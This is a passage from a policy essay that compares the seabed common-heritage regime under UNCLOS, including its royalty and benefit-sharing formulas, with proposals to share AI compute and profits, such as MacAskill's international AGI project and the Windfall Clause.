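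Jaeckel argues that the 1994 changes put the common heritage principle at risk in practice "while maintaining the label". The history of the Enterprise supports her. The Agreement left the Enterprise's work to the Authority's secretariat until there was a joint venture or a first mining contract. Prospective partners proposed joint ventures in 2012 and 2018, but by 2021 neither had led to an independent Enterprise. Meanwhile, the Authority had granted others seven contracts for reserved sites, which were meant to let poor countries mine together. Many of these contracts gave access to companies headquartered in rich countries and sponsored by a developing state.

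The supply of new reserved sites has shrunk too. Since 2010, companies exploring for two other types of deposit, sulphides and metal-rich crusts, have been able to offer the Enterprise a stake in a future mine instead of a second site. Only one of the twelve contracts for these deposits added a reserved site. The Authority made the change because dividing these deposits into equal halves would take a great deal of expensive exploration. But a stake in a mine that may never open is worth less to a developing state than a surveyed site.

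Anderson defends the deal. He thinks an Authority made up only of developing countries could hardly have run an international industry, and notes that the first sixty states to ratify paid a small share of the UN budget. Negotiators also feared two rival regimes, which was reasonable because the United States and several allies already had their own licensing laws. Anderson says the principle itself was never up for renegotiation, and a delegate quoted in UN General Assembly records (1994) welcomed a compromise that "did not erode" it.

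The two sides are talking about different parts of the principle. The ban on claiming the seabed and the requirement to get the Authority's permission both survived. Developing countries lost the means of mining for themselves and the power to outvote industrial states on how the system worked. Without the Agreement, they would probably have held those powers formally, but in an organisation with little money and few members able to mine. Germany joined in October 1994, Japan and France in 1996, and Britain in 1997. The United States did not join, although its objections had shaped the Agreement.

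Wider events may have helped produce the deal. The Agreement's preamble mentions "market-oriented approaches", and Anderson points to privatisation around the world and the end of the Cold War. The timing fits the turn to markets better than the end of the Cold War, because the Group of 77 made its offer in August 1989, three months before the Berlin Wall fell. The turn to markets also helps explain why developing countries accepted in 1994 what they had refused in 1982. Disappointing prospects for mining probably helped as well, since a production ceiling mattered little while nobody was producing. But the concessions follow the American list of 1982 almost item by item. A general turn to markets is unlikely to have produced such a close match if the treaty had not been about to take effect without the richest countries.

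### Proposals to share compute

Compute plays much the same role in AI as ships and dredging equipment do in seabed mining. Several schemes for sharing it exist or have been proposed. The European Union and its partner states jointly buy supercomputers through a body called EuroHPC and give researchers and companies time on them. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI recommended a global fund that would, among other things, help countries that lack computing power use shared machines. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis made a more drastic proposal, under which a single international consortium would develop the most advanced AI and such work would be banned everywhere else.

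Most of these plans borrow from research laboratories, arms control or development aid, and do not invoke the common heritage of mankind. The philosopher William MacAskill models his plan on Intelsat, a satellite consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964, in which countries had votes in proportion to their investment. He sets out the design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), and describes it as tentative work in progress.

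MacAskill's project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The last four are included because they are essential to the chip supply chain. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for much larger training runs than they could otherwise afford. Members would ban training runs above a certain size, initially 10^27 calculations, unless the project approved them.

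The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that kept to the rules, whether or not they joined, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to shares, except that companies could not vote, so the United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States alone, or any four founders together, could block such a decision. The arrangement resembles the Council's chambers of 1994 much more than the Assembly of 1982.

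Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, if technically possible, so that no country could use them without the consent of two-thirds. MacAskill includes both measures in case the United States tries to take over the project once it has AGI. Stopping a government with soldiers and engineers at the site would be harder than any inspection on the seabed.

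#### Why the seabed rules do not transfer easily

Chips and data centres, like training data, are located within states, and most already have owners. A treaty would have to provide for seizing compute or paying for access to it. MacAskill's plan relies mostly on payment, but its ban on large training runs outside the project would prevent one of the most valuable uses of private data centres.

The reserved-site system would cost far more to apply to AI compute than to seabed mining. A mining company could survey a second site for a fraction of the price of a mine, but an AI company under the same rule would have to build a second data centre and give it away. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Nodules can also lie on the seabed for another century without losing their metal, while AI chips fall behind within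 a few years, so a reserved data centre would be worth little by the time an AI version of the Enterprise was ready to use it.

Governments also guard this technology more closely than they guarded mining equipment. In 1982 the United States objected to forcing its companies to sell mining technology, but it now blocks sales of AI technology that its companies want to make. Since October 2022 it has required licences to export advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. An international project would need US permission to put such chips in a Chinese data centre.

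China has its own export controls, and in August 2020 it began requiring licences for several AI technologies, including systems that recommend content to users. The Chinese company ByteDance was then under American pressure to sell TikTok's US business, and the change gave Beijing a say over whether the app's recommendation algorithm could be included in the sale. Neither China nor the United States is likely to accept a general duty to transfer technology like the one in the 1982 text.

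#### Bargaining power

MacAskill argues that other countries could give the United States reasons to share. But developing countries had little to threaten with in 1982, because the metals in the Area were also available on land and the states that objected owned the mining technology. The convention's main benefit to the United States was secure navigation for its ships, and the country has since claimed those rights as customary law without joining.

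Chips are different because suppliers can refuse to sell them to a particular country. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese and South Korean firms supply other essential parts. MacAskill suggests that these countries could threaten to withhold supplies from the United States or to sell to China. If governments came to believe that one country was about to build AGI and leave everyone else powerless, they might make threats that seem absurd today. The United States might then prefer a project it largely controlled to a confrontation with its suppliers.

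So far the pressure has mostly gone the other way. The United States has persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and it has leverage over ASML because the company's machines contain American technology. The plan also leaves Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, out of the founding group to improve the chances that China will join, so the first negotiations would lack one of the strongest potential bargainers. MacAskill also thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as a very important but ordinary technology than to expect a sudden leap to superintelligence. In that case, he writes, sharing costs would matter more to them and the threats would be less plausible.

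Even if the threats worked, they would come from a handful of rich countries that supply chips. Most of the states that voted for the convention in 1982 have no comparable product to withhold. MacAskill acknowledges that his founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to give countries other than the United States any real control over AGI.

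## Who receives the money: seabed royalties and AGI profits

Pardo wanted an agency to control the seabed largely so that the money from it would reach poor countries. Article 140 of UNCLOS requires mining to benefit "mankind as a whole", with particular regard for developing states and for peoples who do not govern themselves. It also requires the Authority to share the financial and other economic benefits fairly, through "any appropriate mechanism".

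The article sets no rate, date or formula. Another article lets the Authority cover its running costs before it shares anything. The Council must agree on the sharing rules by consensus before the Assembly can approve them.

### What a miner would pay

The 1982 text set out what a mining company had to pay. The company owed $500,000 to apply and then $1 million a year until it began production, when it could choose between two systems. Under the first, it paid 5% of the market value of its metal for ten years and 12% after that. A mine selling $1 billion of metal a year would have paid $50 million a year at first and $120 million later. Under the second, it paid 2% of the metal's value, later 4%, plus between 35% and 70% of its net proceeds from mining, depending on how profitable the mine was.

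The 1994 Agreement scrapped these rates, halved the application fee and replaced the rest with general principles. Payments must be fair to both sides, simple to administer and similar to what miners of the same metals pay on land. The Council has to turn these principles into specific figures, which it has been working on as part of the mining regulations.

A presentation by the International Seabed Authority (2026) assumes a royalty of 2.5% of the metal's value in the early years and 7% later. Over the life of one mine, that would bring the Authority about $3.7 billion. The state that sponsors the company would collect another $2.6 billion if it taxed profits at 25%. Together they would take 43% of the mine's profits, the average share for mines on land.

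However, sponsoring states might not charge the tax. The International Seabed Authority's *Equalization Measure Briefing Note* (2023) reports the African states' objection that two of the three published sponsorship agreements exempt the miner completely. Without the tax, the public share of profits falls from 43% to 25%. The Authority is therefore considering an extra charge on companies that pay little tax to their sponsors.

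### Three ways to divide the royalties

Since 2018 the Authority's Finance Committee has worked on how to divide the money among member states. The International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Seabed Mining* (2020) compares three formulas. All of them start from a state's share of the members' total population and adjust it for income per person:

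- **Original formula.** Multiply the state's population share by the average income of all members divided by its own income. Then divide by the sum of the results for all members, so that the shares add up to 100%.
- **Floor and ceiling.** Do the same, but give no state less than 0.001% or more than 16.31%. The ceiling is the largest share that any member pays of the Authority's budget.
- **Geometric mean.** Take the square root of each state's result before adding them up. This narrows the gap between large and small shares.

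The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Germany make a convenient comparison, because each has about 1.25% of the members' population. The International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Sea Mining* (2022) puts Congolese income at $500 per person. German income was roughly $45,000, or 90 times as much. Under the original formula, the Congolese share is therefore 90 times the German one. Under the geometric mean it is about nine and a half times as large, since that is the square root of 90. If the Authority had $500 million to distribute, the results would be:

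| | DR Congo | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 6.5%, or $32 million | 0.07%, or $360,000 |
| Geometric mean | 3.5%, or $17.5 million | 0.37%, or $1.8 million |

The Authority's studies found the geometric mean the most equal of the three, and in 2023 the Finance Committee called it a useful starting point. Yet in this example it nearly halves the poor country's payment and multiplies the rich country's by five. The studies ranked it first because they measured equality between states, as the International Seabed Authority's *Equitable sharing of financial and other benefits from deep seabed mining* acknowledges. The square root shrinks the largest shares, cutting India's from 28% to 7%, and the difference goes to states whose shares were small, such as Germany and Tuvalu. Tuvalu would get about $6 per resident and India less than three cents.

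That is hard to reconcile with a heritage that belongs to all people, though it may be easier with a body in which each state has one vote.

### What each state would receive

A later report to the Finance Committee, by the economist Dale Squires (2025), also takes into account a UN index of how vulnerable a country is to shocks and an estimate of how much of its income depends on circumstances outside its control. Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet, in *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, used Squires's formula to estimate payments to individual states. Greenpeace, which campaigns against seabed mining, commissioned and published their study in February 2026.

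The study assumes six nodule mines in the Pacific, three opening in 2028 and three in 2031, and a royalty that starts at 2% and later rises to 6%. With all six at full production, the Authority would collect $963 million a year. The study subtracts $13 million for running costs and a quarter of the revenue to compensate developing countries whose own mines lose business. That leaves $709 million a year to share, or about nine cents per person on Earth. Pardo had hoped for at least $5 billion a year by 1975.

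| Recipient | Per year, 2028–2030 | Per year, 2036–2056 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | $2.3 million | $23.6 million |
| DR Congo | $896,000 | $9.1 million |
| Average African state | $344,000 | $3.4 million |
| Zambia | $281,000 | $2.8 million |
| Average Pacific island state | $46,000 | $468,000 |
| Marshall Islands | $11,000 | $111,000 |

All amounts are in 2018 dollars. Even the later payments to Zambia come to only 0.014% of its economy. The Marshall Islands earn about $31 million a year from selling tuna fishing rights.

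Some of the figures for individual countries look doubtful. South Africa receives slightly more than the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), which has more people and is far poorer. The cause seems to be the weight for circumstances, which in Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet's version rises when a country's circumstances predict a higher income. The simpler geometric mean would give the DRC about $25 million a year instead of $9 million, but that would still be well under 0.1% of its economy, so the main finding stands.

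The study's claim that mining companies would keep 94% to 98% of revenues is less useful, because revenues are counted before subtracting the cost of building and running the mines. The Authority estimates that its royalties would equal about a quarter of profits.

### A fund instead of cash

Because the payments would be so small, the International Seabed Authority has also considered not paying states at all. Its *ISA Technical Study 31* gives three arguments for spending the money on joint projects: governments might not use cash to benefit their people, they would neglect things that help everyone, such as deep-sea research, and each of 167 states would receive too little for anything ambitious. The study's arguments for cash are that it is simpler and lets each country decide what it needs.

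The proposal, which has had several names, is now called the Common Heritage Fund. In July 2025 the Assembly asked for a detailed plan, which the consultant Cooper then set out in *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund*. The plan has two parts. The first caps what each eligible state can receive, using the geometric mean and the vulnerability index, but a state gets money only if it submits an acceptable project. The second pays for training and research centres.

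Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet object that this makes the owners apply for the money. States with experienced scientists and officials will write better proposals than those without, and some of the research may mainly help the mining companies. Cooper's plan partly addresses the first problem by offering grants of up to $15,000 towards preparing an application. It would also bar the fund from paying for work that is the mining companies' responsibility.

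A research fund is probably a better use of the money than sending $11,000 to the Marshall Islands, but it falls far short of what developing countries thought they had won in 1970. Article 140 is loose enough to allow either a fund or payments to individual countries.

### Why there are no royalties yet

The choice is still theoretical because nobody has mined the Area commercially. Companies have paid the Authority fees but no royalties. By July 2025 the Authority had issued 31 exploration contracts but none for commercial mining, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). In February 2026 it still had no rules under which it could issue a mining contract.

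The treaty's terms alone do not seem to explain the lack of mining. Reagan said they would deter it, but the United States never accepted them, and the companies it licensed in 1984 did not mine either. The industry has done no better in national waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction. Papua New Guinea granted the Canadian company Nautilus Minerals a lease to mine its seabed in 2011. The company ran out of money and collapsed in 2019 without producing any metal for sale.

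Costs and prices explain these failures better. Mining several kilometres down is expensive, and new mines on land have kept the metals cheap. Nickel fell from about $26,000 a tonne in 2022 to about $15,000 in 2025, mostly because Indonesia produced so much of it. Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet cite recent studies of nodules near the Cook Islands and American Samoa that found little prospect of profit. Opponents of mining commissioned those studies, but no real mine has tested the Authority's more hopeful model, in which miners earn a return of nearly 16% a year after tax.

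The treaty matters more now than it did in the 1980s. The Metals Company says it is ready to mine, and the lack of rules is one reason it sought a US permit. The company would pay the Authority nothing for mining under that permit. Congress included a small tax for a future international fund in its 1980 seabed law, but the tax lapsed in 1990.

### Proposals to share the gains from AI

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. This is close to the language of Article 140, but there is no treaty or Authority to enforce it. Bostrom suggested that companies could start by promising to share any profits above a very high level, such as a trillion dollars a year. The promise would cost them almost nothing,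 since hardly any company expects to earn that much.

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues developed this into a legal proposal in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). A company would sign a binding contract to give away part of its profits if they ever reached a certain share of world output. The report's example works like income tax, with a higher rate on each successive slice:

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate on that slice |
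|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose world output is $120 trillion and an AI company makes a profit of $3 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $120 billion. On the next $1,080 billion it owes 1%, or $10.8 billion. On the remaining $1,800 billion it owes 20%, or $360 billion. The total is about $371 billion, which is 12% of its profit and about $45 for every person in the world.

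No company has ever made a profit of that size. Alphabet, which owns Google, earned about $132 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising, and would have owed roughly $150 million if it had signed. OpenAI would owe nothing because it runs at a loss. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion in late November 2026, according to Fortune (December 2026).

A levy on revenue would raise money sooner. At 1%, OpenAI alone would pay $500 million a year, or about six cents per person. The total is more than half of what six deep-sea mines might one day leave for sharing. But companies would owe the levy even while losing money. Seabed royalties have the same drawback, which is one reason the Authority plans to charge less in a mine's early years.

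#### Getting the owners to agree

Unlike the seabed, AI already brings in a great deal of money. But the money belongs to companies and their shareholders, who would have to give it up voluntarily or pay it in tax.

The Windfall Clause relies on companies' consent. They would sign it before any of them knows who will win, when the expected cost of the promise is low, but they might not keep it. In 2019 OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment and promised everything above that to its non-profit parent. Six years later, in October 2025, when very large profits had become easier to imagine, it dropped the limit. The non-profit instead received about 26% of the company, a stake that may turn out to be worth a great deal. A contract would be harder to rewrite if it had outside beneficiaries who could sue.

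Governments could tax the companies without their consent. Britain has charged large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces 2% of their British revenue since 2020, but it keeps the money. The United States objects to such taxes, and Canada cancelled its own in 2025 to restart trade talks with Washington.

UNCLOS contains one precedent for sharing money from a resource that has an owner. Some countries' continental shelves extend more than 200 nautical miles from the coast, and the oil and minerals beyond that distance belong to the coastal state. Under Article 82, that state must pay 1% of the value of production in the sixth year of operation, rising to 7% from the twelfth, through the Authority to other members. Coastal states accepted this in return for recognition of their rights to the outer shelf. No state has yet made a payment. An AI levy would need a similar exchange,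 and it is unclear what other countries could offer the United States that it wants as much.

#### Buying shares

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom describes an arrangement that needs much less agreement. Private companies would develop AGI under government regulation, and people and governments everywhere could buy shares in them. Foreign shareholders would then profit from AGI and have some say in how the companies behaved. The plan is more realistic than a new treaty because it uses existing company law and stock markets.

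Buying shares in AI companies would do little for countries without money to invest. Zambia has about 0.26% of the world's population. To own 0.26% of an AI company worth $1 trillion, it would have to spend $2.6 billion, or a tenth of its annual output. Norway could easily buy the same stake out of its oil fund. Share prices also include the profits that investors expect, so buyers earn more than an ordinary return only if AI turns out better than the market thinks. Common heritage would give Zambia its share without payment. The two approaches could be combined if companies or rich governments donated shares to a fund for poorer countries, but the donors would have to agree to give them away.

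### Whether sharing is needed, possible and safe

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues (2025) set out three ways that countries with advanced AI could share its benefits. They could share the resources needed to build AI, such as compute and data, give other countries access to finished AI systems, or pass on part of the financial proceeds.

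One objection is that the market will spread much of the benefit anyway. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created, and that most of the rest went to consumers. Free chatbots already reach people in most countries. This is a good argument against treating company profits as the whole benefit of AI. It is less reassuring for people who lack electricity or a good internet connection, or whose work AI replaces. If a call-centre worker in Manila loses a job to AI, a free chatbot does little to make up for it, and the company that saves the wages may be in Texas.

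Sharing may also be politically impossible, since the countries and companies with the most to give have the least reason to agree. The record of digital taxes supports this. The usual reply is to start small, with promises that take effect only if profits become enormous. The Windfall Clause proposes such a promise, but six years after its publication no leading AI company had signed it.

The third worry is that sharing could be dangerous. Compute and powerful models can help a government spy on its citizens or a criminal attack computer networks, and nobody can take back model weights once they are out. This is a much stronger objection to sharing technology than to sharing money. Still, a corrupt government can steal cash, and a levy could put careful companies at a disadvantage if their rivals do not pay it. A very high profit threshold reduces the second risk but delays any payment.

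Governments that get part of their income from a levy on an industry also have a reason to want that industry to grow. Mpoto Bombaka and Tippet warn that the Authority might issue more mining licences just to increase its small income. States that depended on AI profits could likewise become reluctant to slow AI development, even for safety reasons. Paying them from a fund that spreads its income over many years would weaken that incentive but not remove it.
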